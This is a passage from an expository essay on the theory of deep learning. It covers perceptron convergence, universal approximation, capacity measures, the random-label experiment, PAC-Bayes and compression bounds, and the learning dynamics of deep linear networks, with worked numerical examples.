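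In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield used similar mathematics to describe memory. His network has many units, each with a state sᵢ of 1 (on) or 0 (off), and a weight wᵢⱼ between each pair. A unit switches on if its total input hᵢ, the weighted sum of the other units' states, is positive, and off otherwise. Hopfield defined the network's energy as minus the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs. When a unit changes, the energy changes by −hᵢ times the change in sᵢ. Units switch on only when hᵢ is positive and off only when it is not, so the energy never rises and the network eventually settles. If the weights put stored patterns at the low points of the energy, the network can start from a damaged pattern and restore it.

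Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others developed Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine, which learns a probability distribution over patterns. The Nobel Committee says it had limited practical use at first. A simplified version helped researchers train deep networks in the 2000s, until other methods replaced it. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this line of work, though neither the Hopfield network nor the Boltzmann machine is part of a modern chatbot.

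The physicists also brought a way to study typical cases instead of the worst case. In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner published a calculation of how many random patterns a perceptron with N weights can learn to label. She treated the patterns like the random disorder in certain magnetic alloys, and calculated how much of the space of possible weights still labels every pattern correctly as patterns are added. The limit is 2N patterns when N is large, as Marc Mézard explains in *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989). A perceptron with 1,000 weights can therefore typically learn random labels for up to about 2,000 patterns, and beyond that usually no set of weights works.

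### The perceptron convergence theorem

Gardner worked out when a perceptron's task is likely to be possible. An older theorem guarantees that training will succeed if the task is possible, and gives an upper limit on the number of mistakes the perceptron will make during training.

Each example is a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1. The perceptron has a list of weights w, all zero at first. Its output is the sign of w·x, the weighted total of its inputs. It changes the weights only after a mistake, when it replaces w with w + yx. A total of zero counts as a mistake. A bias is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

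The theorem makes two assumptions. No example is longer than R, where the length |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is also some list of weights u, of length 1, for which y(u·x) is at least γ on every example, where γ is greater than zero. In other words, a flat boundary separates the two classes with a gap of at least γ on each side, called the margin. The perceptron doesn't know u. The proof compares two measurements of w after M mistakes:

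1. Each mistake adds y(u·x) to u·w, and this is at least γ. After M mistakes, u·w is at least Mγ.
2. Each mistake changes the squared length of w from |w|² to |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|². The middle term is zero or negative because the perceptron got the example wrong, so the squared length grows by at most R². After M mistakes, |w| is at most R√M.
3. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot be greater than |w|. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which rearranges to M ≤ (R/γ)².

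If R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. A 101st mistake would require u·w to be at least 10.1 when the length of w is at most √101, or about 10.05, which is impossible. The number of inputs does not appear in the bound, so the limit is still 100 for a perceptron with ten million inputs. Theorists still use this fact, for example in *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026).

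*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits the theorem to Albert Novikoff, as most accounts do, but several people had proved it before him. In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, Novikoff (1963) calls it one of the field's most frequently re-proved results and says that some early proofs were unclear enough to make "reasonable men" doubt it. His own report shows only that the number of mistakes is finite, using the same contradiction between the weight vector's fast growth in one direction and the slow growth of its length.

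With a little more mathematics, the theorem helps answer all three questions about a trained system. During training, the perceptron makes at most 100 corrections before it stops making mistakes. A theorem that Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013) quote in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* turns this limit into a prediction about new data. Suppose the perceptron makes one pass through a million examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the future ones. Then, with a probability of at least 95%, a suitably chosen version of w from that pass is wrong on at most about 2.5% of new examples.

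The perceptron's weights are the sum of the examples it got wrong, each multiplied by its label, so anyone can trace a weight back to the data that produced it. An input's distance from the decision boundary is |w·x| divided by |w|, and no smaller change to the input can change the answer.

### Where the proof breaks down

Mohri and Rostamizadeh note that real data usually have no clean boundary between the classes. They also give bounds for this case, with an added penalty for examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. In language the problem is more basic, because a sentence can continue in several ways and no rule predicts every next token correctly.

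Deep networks cause a more serious problem for the first step of the proof, which requires every correction to make progress towards one fixed solution u. A perceptron's correction, yx, does not depend on its current weights, but in the two-weight network each weight's correction depends on the other weight. From a bad starting point, training that network makes no progress, even though a perfect solution exists.

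If two sets of perceptron weights each classify every example correctly, their average does too. This isn't true of the two-weight network. It fits its example perfectly with weights of 1.25 and 0.8, or of 0.5 and 2, but their average, 0.875 and 1.4, gives an output of 1.225 instead of 1. The perceptron's solutions form a convex set, which is a set that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Many classical guarantees about training depend on convexity.

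The proof also treats R and γ as fixed. This was reasonable for Rosenblatt's machine, because training did not change its earlier weights. In a deep network, training changes the earlier layers and therefore the activations that reach the last layer, so the margin changes too. The theorem can still be applied to the last layer if all the others are frozen, but it doesn't explain how the frozen layers came to produce useful activations, which is a large part of what people want to know about deep learning.

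Simon and colleagues similarly say that classical learning theory as a whole works best for simple, convex models with few parameters, and that deep networks train and generalise better than it can guarantee or explain. The old theorems are still true, but they cover too little of how today's networks behave. Both the theorems and the networks have the weakness of assuming that future data will resemble the training data. A perceptron trained on the pneumonia scans could have had the 2.5% guarantee and still done badly in Indiana.

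### What the steam engine does and doesn't show

Much of this mathematics came from people who were not thinking about learning machines, though Novikoff, Valiant and Gardner were studying learning directly. This history also makes old mathematics look more useful than it was, because it leaves out the many theories that never helped anyone build a network. So although it is good evidence that borrowed mathematics can work, it is weak evidence that the missing theory of deep learning has already been published.

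In several cases, practice came first. Cauchy used gradient descent without a proof that it converges, and Rosenblatt built perceptrons before Novikoff refined the theory. The steam engine is the standard example. Crawford (2018) points out that inventors didn't need thermodynamics to build the first engines, only to optimise them, but they did need to know something about atmospheric pressure. John Smeaton then made large improvements by careful measurement. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), an engine built in 1775 produced 72 horsepower, against 60 for its predecessors combined, and burned roughly 60% as much coal. Today's engineers improve networks similarly, by running many tests and keeping what works.

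In 1824, Sadi Carnot showed theoretically that the temperatures of the heat source and the cold sink limit how much work any engine can get from heat, whatever its design. In modern terms, the largest possible share is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, it is 26%. Smeaton could not have established this limit by testing engines, because it also covers engines that nobody has built. This is the best support that the analogy gives to people who want a theory of deep learning, because it suggests that a theory can arrive late, ignore most of the details and still give engineers important information.

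It gives less support to the hope that such a theory will make individual networks trustworthy. Carnot's limit holds for every engine, so an inspector can't use it to find out whether a particular boiler has a cracked plate. Engines also turned out to obey laws involving a few measurable quantities, such as heat, work and temperature. Nobody knows yet whether a large network's most important behaviour depends on so few quantities, especially when so much of that behaviour comes from the data.

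The analogy is also a weaker argument for new mathematics than for new theory. Carnot's argument needed very little mathematics, and Rudolf Clausius, who later introduced entropy, mostly used existing calculus. The new part was entropy itself. Deep learning may likewise need someone to work out what to measure before it needs new theorems.

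## What a network can represent, and why it generalises

Theorists have tried to measure several properties of neural networks, beginning with the range of functions a network can represent. The results on this are clear, but they explain little about why a trained network does well on new data, which is the harder part of understanding training.

### One hidden layer is enough

In 1989, George Cybenko proved the universal approximation theorem, and Kurt Hornik and two colleagues published a similar result. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, ranks the theorem among the most fundamental results about neural networks. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute f(x) = Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with one term for each neuron j. For any continuous function g on a cube of inputs and any tolerance ε > 0, there is some number of neurons and some setting of their weights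 for which f(x) is within ε of g(x) at every point of the cube. Cybenko's proof covered S-shaped activation functions. Later proofs cover every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, including the ReLU.

With one input, it is easy to see why. Suppose g is x² between 0 and 1. A chain of ten straight lines can follow the curve closely, and each ReLU neuron supplies one bend in the chain:

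f(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.9)

These ten neurons give exactly x² at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and are off by at most 0.0025 in between. Doubling the number of neurons cuts the largest error to a quarter.

For a function of several inputs, we first add together enough waves of the form cos(w·x + c), which can come as close as we like to any continuous function on the cube. Each wave varies in only one direction, so we can approximate it with the one-input method, using neurons whose weights all point in that direction. Adding the waves still takes only one hidden layer.

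But a network may need an enormous number of neurons to represent a function. A grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points for two inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred inputs. The number of neurons can grow in a similar way if the function has no helpful structure.

### What depth adds

Universal approximation gives no reason to use more than one hidden layer. Matus Telgarsky gave one using a sawtooth function. Two neurons can make a single tooth with the formula t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

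Applying the same formula to the output gives t(t(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) completes a full tooth, and it completes another as t(x) comes back down. Each repeat doubles the number of teeth, so ten layers of two neurons make 512 teeth, or 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU neuron adds at most one bend, so producing the same function takes at least 1,023 neurons instead of 20. Matching a twenty-layer network of 40 neurons takes more than a million.

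Allowing the shallow network to approximate the sawtooth, rather than match it exactly, does not help much. A function with few straight pieces can cross the height ½ only a few times, while the sawtooth crosses it twice per tooth, so the function must miss most of the teeth. Telgarsky's theorem of 2016 extends this argument to networks with several layers. He chose the sawtooth because it favours depth. The theorem proves that depth can save a vast number of neurons on some functions, but not that recognising photographs or continuing sentences requires such a function.

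### Good weights and bad weights

Both theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and neither shows that training will find them. Even in the two-weight network, training can miss a perfect solution. A network that reached zero training loss could still generalise badly, because large networks can represent bad solutions as easily as good ones.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this for finite datasets. For any n different examples with d numbers each, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs. The proof projects the examples onto a line, in a direction that keeps them distinct, which takes d weights. It then places one neuron's threshold just before each example, so the first neuron is active on every example, the second on all but the first, and so on. We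 can therefore choose the output weights in order, using each one to set the output for the next example without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. After the cropping that Zhang and colleagues used, each image is a list of 2,352 numbers. A network with 122,352 weights can therefore label every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 often have over a million weights, so something other than the ability to fit the data must lead training to a good solution.

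### Capacity

The classical answer was to keep the family of functions small, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 rules. For infinite families, theorists replaced the number of rules with a measure of capacity.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight ways, provided the points are not in a row. They cannot separate any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is three. For the corners of a square, the two impossible labelings are the XOR patterns that the single unit could not compute. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between training error and true error is at most roughly √(V/n) for every function in the family at once, where V is the VC dimension and n is the number of independent examples.

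Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that such a guarantee can cover every possible distribution of data if and only if the capacity is finite. They also warn against equating capacity with the number of weights. The curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number but infinite VC dimension, because α can be chosen to fit any pattern of labels on well-chosen points.

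Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit noise. To calculate it, theorists label the n training examples +1 or −1 at random, find the function in the family that agrees best with the labels, and average the product of label and output over the examples. They then average the result over many random labellings. The complexity is near 0 for a family that cannot fit noise and 1 for a family that always fits it perfectly. For yes-or-no classification, the true error is at most the training error plus the Rademacher complexity plus a small allowance for an unlucky sample. If the complexity is 1, theorists call the bound vacuous, because it only limits the error to 100%.

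### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues tried the coin-tossing test on real networks. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard image networks on it with the same settings as before. The labels no longer had any connection with the pictures, so there was nothing to learn. The table gives results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

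| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

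Guessing would score 10% on the test. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without tuning for the task.

The experiment undermines VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations, because networks that fit noise almost perfectly must have close to the maximum capacity. Considering only the functions that gradient descent can reach doesn't save these explanations. Gradient descent found the weights that fit the random labels, so, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, those functions aren't a simple subset of what the architecture can represent.

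Another classical explanation is uniform stability, which measures how much replacing a single training example can change a training method's output. This worst-case measure does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain why true labels lead to good test scores but random labels do not.

The remaining possible explanation was regularisation, which means measures that discourage complicated fits. Removing weight decay and augmentation lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but stayed far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The ImageNet network also fitted 91.18% of the random labels even with weight decay and dropout, a method that switches off random activations during training. AlexNet, however, failed to fit the random labels with weight decay on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation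 can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

The explanations that failed all apply equally to the true and the random labels. The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels, or on which of the many possible solutions training finds.

### How training chooses among perfect fits

Zhang and colleagues looked for such an explanation in linear models, where the mathematics is easy. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs 3 and 4 and target 5. Any weights with 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, and there are infinitely many such pairs, including (1, 0.5) and (3, −1).

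Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with loss ½(3w₁ + 4w₂ − 5)² and learning rate 0.01. The error is −5, so the first step adds 0.01 × 5 × (3, 4) and the weights become (0.15, 0.2). The output is then 1.25 and the error −3.75, so the next step adds 0.01 × 3.75 × (3, 4) and the weights become (0.2625, 0.35). Each step removes a quarter of the remaining error. Every step also points in the direction (3, 4), because the gradient is always a multiple of the input. The weights can therefore only end at (0.6, 0.8), where that direction meets the line of solutions.

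It is also the shortest solution, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Every other solution is (0.6, 0.8) plus some multiple s of (4, −3). These two vectors are perpendicular, so the solution's squared length is 1 + 25s². Gradient descent reaches the shortest solution here even though the loss doesn't penalise long ones. Researchers call this built-in preference implicit bias. The result depends on the starting point. From (0.4, −0.3), where the output is also zero, gradient descent ends at (1, 0.5). The two solutions can make different predictions on new inputs, and for (4, −3) the shortest gives 0 while the other gives 2.5.

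The same reasoning works for any linear model with more weights than examples, since the weights remain a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues calculated the shortest exact fit for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a version of the method that compares images with one another. Its test error was only 1.2%, with no regularisation. Processing the images with a wavelet transform first reduced the error to 0.6% but increased the length of the solution from about 220 to 390. So shortness doesn't predict which of two methods will do better, and Zhang and colleagues described it as only a very small part of the explanation.

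Deep networks are harder still to analyse, because the gradient also depends on the weights. Training brings the two-weight network to its shortest solution, (1, 1), only if its weights start equal.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

In 2019, Belkin and three colleagues brought another puzzle to wide attention. They found that, as a model gets more weights, its test error often falls, rises, and then falls again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. The second fall sometimes takes the error below its earlier minimum. Textbook theory predicted only the first fall and the rise, as the model first picks up real patterns and then starts to fit noise. Belkin's group called the curve double descent, and also found it in some models that are not neural networks.

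The one-example model shows how extra weights can help. With only the input 3, the single solution is w = 5/3, of length 1.67. Adding the input 4 brings the shortest length down to 1, and adding a third input, 12, brings it down to 5/13, or about 0.38. The shortest solution can never get longer as inputs are added, since the new weights can always be zero. Errors in the target also do less damage. If the target is wrong by 1, the weights change by a length of 0.33 with one input, 0.2 with two and 0.08 with three. The damage is worst around the point where the model has just enough weights to fit the data, because only one solution is then available and it has to fit every error.

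Suppose 5% of all labels are mistakes that nothing in the input could reveal. A network that fits its training labels exactly, mistakes included, will be wrong on at least 5% of new labels, however much data it has. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this argument to show that no classical bound on the gap between training error and true error could shrink to zero here. But a true error only slightly above 5% would be an excellent result, since no network could get below 5%.

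In 2020, Bartlett and three colleagues worked out when linear regression can achieve something similar, and named it benign overfitting. Roughly, the data must have a few important directions and a very large number of unimportant ones over which the fit can spread the errors. Suppose each of 1,000 training examples has one useful input, equal to 1 or −1, and a million useless ones, each 0.003 or −0.003 at random. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights gives the useful input a weight within about 1% of the right one. It absorbs the errors in the training labels by giving tiny weights to the useless inputs. On a new example, the effects of these tiny weights mostly cancel out, and the training errors disturb the prediction by only about 4% of their typical size. With only 1,000 useless inputs, the effects would cancel much less well.

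This is a proper explanation with checkable conditions, but it covers only models that are linear in their weights. In a deep network, activations take the place of the inputs, and training changes them, so we cannot check in advance whether they will have enough harmless directions.

### Bounds based on short descriptions

Some theorists kept the idea of a guarantee but stopped measuring the whole family. Before seeing any data, give each function h that the network could compute a share P(h) of a total of 1. The shares are called a prior. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over n independent examples, every h then satisfies:

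true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof is much like the one for 1,000 rules, except that the shares can be unequal. A function with a large share gets a strong guarantee, even if the family also contains countless functions that fit noise.

File formats provide a convenient way to assign the shares. A function that fits into a file of C bits gets a share of about 2^(−C), so ln(1/P) is about 0.69C. For 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the square-root term drops below 100% once the file is smaller than about 18,000 bytes, and below 10% at about 180 bytes. The small Inception network takes up 6.6 million bytes at the usual 32 bits per weight, which gives a bound of over 1,900%, so it must be compressed heavily before the bound is informative.

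The formula also passes the random-label test. Each random label among ten classes contains 3.32 bits, so a network that has memorised 50,000 of them cannot be compressed below about 20,700 bytes. At that size the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds, which date from the 1990s, extend the idea from one function to a probability distribution Q over many. The term ln(1/P) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P, which measures how far Q departs from the prior P. Specifying a weight takes only 3 bits if it works equally well anywhere in an eighth of its prior range, but 10 bits if it must be right to one part in 1,024.

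*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that compression bounds can now give useful guarantees for real networks. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used refined versions of these bounds to prove, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images, under the usual assumption that new images come from the same distribution as the training images.

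### Bounds for language models

Language models are a harder case. The tokens in a text are not independent, so the simplest approach treats each document as one example, but the models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lotfi's group obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models this way. To do so, the group had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which severely reduced their performance, and the bounds apply only to the compressed models.

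Lotfi's group later derived a bound that counts tokens instead of documents, and Finzi and colleagues tightened it. The main term in their bound is the complexity multiplied by the loss of random guessing. The complexity is roughly the number of weights per training token, times the bits needed to store each weight, times ln 2. With 20 tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, it is about 0.1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats. They add smaller terms for the variation in the loss, the rounding of the weights and a technical adjustment to the model's probabilities. For a typical model with a training loss of about 2 nats, they bound the gap at about 1.8 nats.

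A loss of 2 nats means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of 13.5%. The bound of 3.8 nats guarantees only about 2.2%. That is around a thousand times better than guessing, but much worse than models do in practice. When a model sees each text only once or a few times, its test loss is usually very close to its training loss.

Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, and found that it was tighter for larger models. Rounding the weights to 4 bits degraded larger models less, and their loss varied less from token to token. An alternative estimate of the information in a model, based on how quickly the loss fell during training, suggests that this information grows more slowly than the training data, which would tighten the bound further at larger sizes. At Pythia's sizes, though, this estimate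 gave looser bounds. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why the models' complexity is low.

The bound also applies only to new next tokens in contexts that occurred in training, so it does not directly cover contexts the model has never processed, which are what most users type.

Other attempts can yield bounds only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses, rather than its weights. For GPT-2 Small, it obtains a bound of 14.84 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. This bound guarantees that the model gives the correct token about 1.7 times the probability that guessing would. With a smaller calibration sample, the bound was vacuous.

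Another approach keeps the model fixed and applies the bound only to the choice of prompt, the instruction placed before the user's text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that even this choice can be too wide for small datasets. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, there are 50,000²⁰ possible 20-token prompts. If they all have equal shares, the formula above bounds the gap at about 33% with 1,000 examples and is vacuous with 100. A prior that favours plausible prompts can tighten the bound.

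### Wilson's case that little of this is mysterious

Wilson thinks theorists should have expected most of these results. He argues that overparametrisation (having more weights than examples), double descent and benign overfitting also occur in other models and can be explained by older theory. They require a flexible family of functions and a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. Wilson would keep complicated functions in the family but make them less preferred, whereas classical advice was to remove them.

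Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of each power xʲ. Because γ is greater than 1, the penalty grows with the power. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times as large as the penalty on an equal coefficient of x. On data that lie near a simple curve, the polynomial follows the curve. On pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits every point. So this model can memorise noise but still generalise, like the networks in the random-label experiment, and anyone who has taken a statistics course can understand it. Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a statistical method far older than modern deep learning. Physicists had described double descent by 1989.

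The formal part of Wilson's argument uses the bound based on P(h) and PAC-Bayes bounds. These bounds were already in textbooks, do not penalise a model for being able to fit noise, and can be calculated for a trained network from its training loss and the size of its compressed file. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple. Wilson answers that compressed size is such a measure, and adds that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do.

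Wilson lists several things that set neural networks apart, including their ability to learn useful representations and the way a single architecture works on many kinds of data. He also says it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

That open question is the main weakness of Wilson's argument as an explanation. His polynomial is biased towards simple curves because he added a penalty to its loss. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without regularisation had no such penalty, so their bias has to come from the architecture, the training procedure and the data. A theory should derive the bias from these, which is also the standard that Simon and colleagues set for learning mechanics.

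Sterkenburg and colleagues also object to the reasoning behind the word "simple". Classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a family of functions. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of a single function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. Which functions count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them, since a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another.

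Wilson can correctly reply that the bound with P(h) applies to individual functions, but it holds for any prior chosen in advance. Someone could assign a prior probability of one half to a complicated function, and if that function fit 50,000 examples, the guarantee would be excellent. The guarantee depends on making a good bet before seeing the data, so simplicity matters only if simple functions are a good bet for the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this is an assumption about the data that does not follow from the theorem.

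Wilson seems right that the old bounds can certify that a trained network generalises, and that fitting noise never contradicted statistics. But certifying a network after training doesn't explain why training produced one that generalises.

People have suggested several explanations. The world may produce mostly simple patterns, though that is a very broad claim to base a theory on. People may create some of the simplicity when they collect and sort data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward propose, more narrowly, that photographs have a distinctive statistical structure that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Damien Teney and colleagues trace the preference for simplicity partly to the ReLU, and find that it suits images better than tables of data. If that is right, there may be no single preference that explains all of deep learning.

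Wilson doubts that the training procedure is essential to generalisation. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found some with a low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He infers that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise outnumber those that don't. Singular learning theory develops a related idea with its learning coefficient. Other theorists attribute generalisation more to the order in which networks learn patterns during training, though all these accounts could be partly right.

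The random-label table provides a good test for any of these theories. Inception and the network with three plain hidden layers have about the same number of weights, and both fitted the true CIFAR-10 training labels perfectly, but Inception scored 85.75% on new images and the plain network only 52.39%. Compressing the two networks after training might show which one should get the better guarantee. Predicting the difference before training would require a theory of how each architecture processes photographs as its weights begin to change.

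## How training moves the weights

Gradient descent determines which of the many perfect fits a network reaches, so theorists study the path the weights take. They usually begin with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate η goes to zero. In this limit the weights move continuously, with velocity dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). One unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps, so 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 10 steps at 0.1 both approximate the flow over one unit of time. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it never rises.

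If the loss were convex, its gradient would be zero only at a best solution, so training could not stop anywhere else. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, even without activation functions. For example, the two-weight network without its ReLU, with weights a and b, has loss ½(1 − ab)² when trained on input 1 and target 1. The gradient is zero at (0, 0), but this point is a saddle, which is neither a minimum nor a maximum. A small increase in both weights lowers the loss, while a small increase in one and decrease in the other raises it. Gradient flow moves very slowly near a saddle.

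A network without activation functions is a deep linear network. As *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains, its hidden layers still change how it learns, so it is useful for studying how depth affects training.

### Learning in stages

Suppose the target is s instead of 1. Gradient flow then gives da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab), so the product u = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). If the weights start equal they stay equal, a² + b² is 2u, and

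du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor 2u slows learning at the start, because neither weight has much effect while the other is small. Solving the equation shows that u takes time ln((s − u₀)/u₀)/(2s) to grow from a starting value u₀ to half of s. From a start of 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 gets halfway at t = 1.04 and a pattern of strength 1 at t = 3.45. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 104 and 345 steps.

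A larger network can learn both patterns together, with a separate pair of weights for each:

| Time | Product for strength 4 | Product for strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

The total loss drops from about 8.5 to 0.49 by t = 1.5, then falls only to 0.45 over the next half unit of time. During this plateau the network is near another saddle, where it has learned the strong pattern but barely started learning the weak one. Someone watching only the loss might think training had finished.

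The stages come from depth. A model with a single weight w obeys dw/dt = s − w, so if it starts from zero, it gets halfway to s at t = 0.69 whatever the strength s. Smaller starting weights move the stages further apart. If u starts at a millionth instead of a thousandth, the halfway times become 1.90 and 6.91, which roughly doubles the gap.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the same equation can describe linear networks with many inputs and outputs. They used the singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into components. Each component pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs and has its own strength s. For a network learning about living things, the strongest component might separate animals from plants, since many properties depend on that distinction, and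 a weaker one might separate birds from fish. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the components, each component follows the equation for u without affecting the others.

Those are strict conditions, so Saxe and colleagues also ran simulations on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. A network with a smooth nonlinear activation function, tanh, behaved similarly, though the researchers warned that this probably depends on the task. Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to model how infants acquire concepts. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), linear networks qualitatively reproduce much of that development, including learning broad distinctions before fine ones.

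Ordinary networks often learn simple functions first too, and Simon and colleagues cite four studies of this from 2019 to 2023. They also list conditions that strengthen the preference for a few strong components, including smaller starting weights and more layers. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports the result stated in its title. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Yedi Zhang, Saxe and Peter Latham that attributes a simplicity bias in several architectures to movement from saddle to saddle.

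The order in which a deep linear network learns patterns depends on their strength in the data, and a strong pattern need not be simple in any other sense. This result is therefore only loosely connected to the idea that networks learn simple patterns first. Researchers studying nonlinear networks have to choose their own measure of simplicity, so their studies do not all test the same claim.

Other experiments test which features a trained network relies on. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predict the label perfectly. Scrambling the complex features left the trained networks' accuracy perfect, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to about the level of guessing. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for networks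 with one hidden layer, on data that a flat boundary can separate. Such a network depends mainly on the direction that separates the classes, even if more complex features would make it more robust. The preference for simple features, which helps networks generalise, can therefore also make them fragile. Staged learning could explain this preference, since a feature that removes the whole error early leaves no gradient for the others.

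### What training cannot change

Gradient flow keeps certain combinations of weights constant. In the network with output a·b·x, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so a² − b² stays constant.

This is enough to work out where training ends. In the earlier example, the weights began at 1 and 0.25, so a² − b² is 0.9375 throughout. The only positive weights with that difference and a product of 1 are 1.254 and 0.797, which is close to where gradient descent ended. It could not reach (1, 1), the shortest solution, because a² − b² is zero there.

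Saxe and colleagues trace the constant to a symmetry. Multiplying a by some number and dividing b by it leaves the output unchanged, and Emmy Noether's theorem links such symmetries to conserved quantities. The result also follows directly. A tiny rescaling moves the weights in the direction (a, −b). Since the loss doesn't change, the gradient has no component in that direction, so a·∂L/∂a − b·∂L/∂b = 0. Under gradient flow, the left side is −½ times the rate of change of a² − b², so a² − b² stays constant.

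The argument doesn't depend on the formula for the loss, so it holds for any loss and any data. It also holds for ReLU networks, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For each hidden neuron, the sum of the squared incoming weights, including the bias, minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant. A hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons therefore has 1,000 such constants, all set by the starting weights.

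The finite steps used in real training break these laws slightly. If e is the error s − ab, one step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²e². In the example, a² − b² shrinks by about 2% over all of training. This shrinkage matters much more with larger steps.

### The edge of stability

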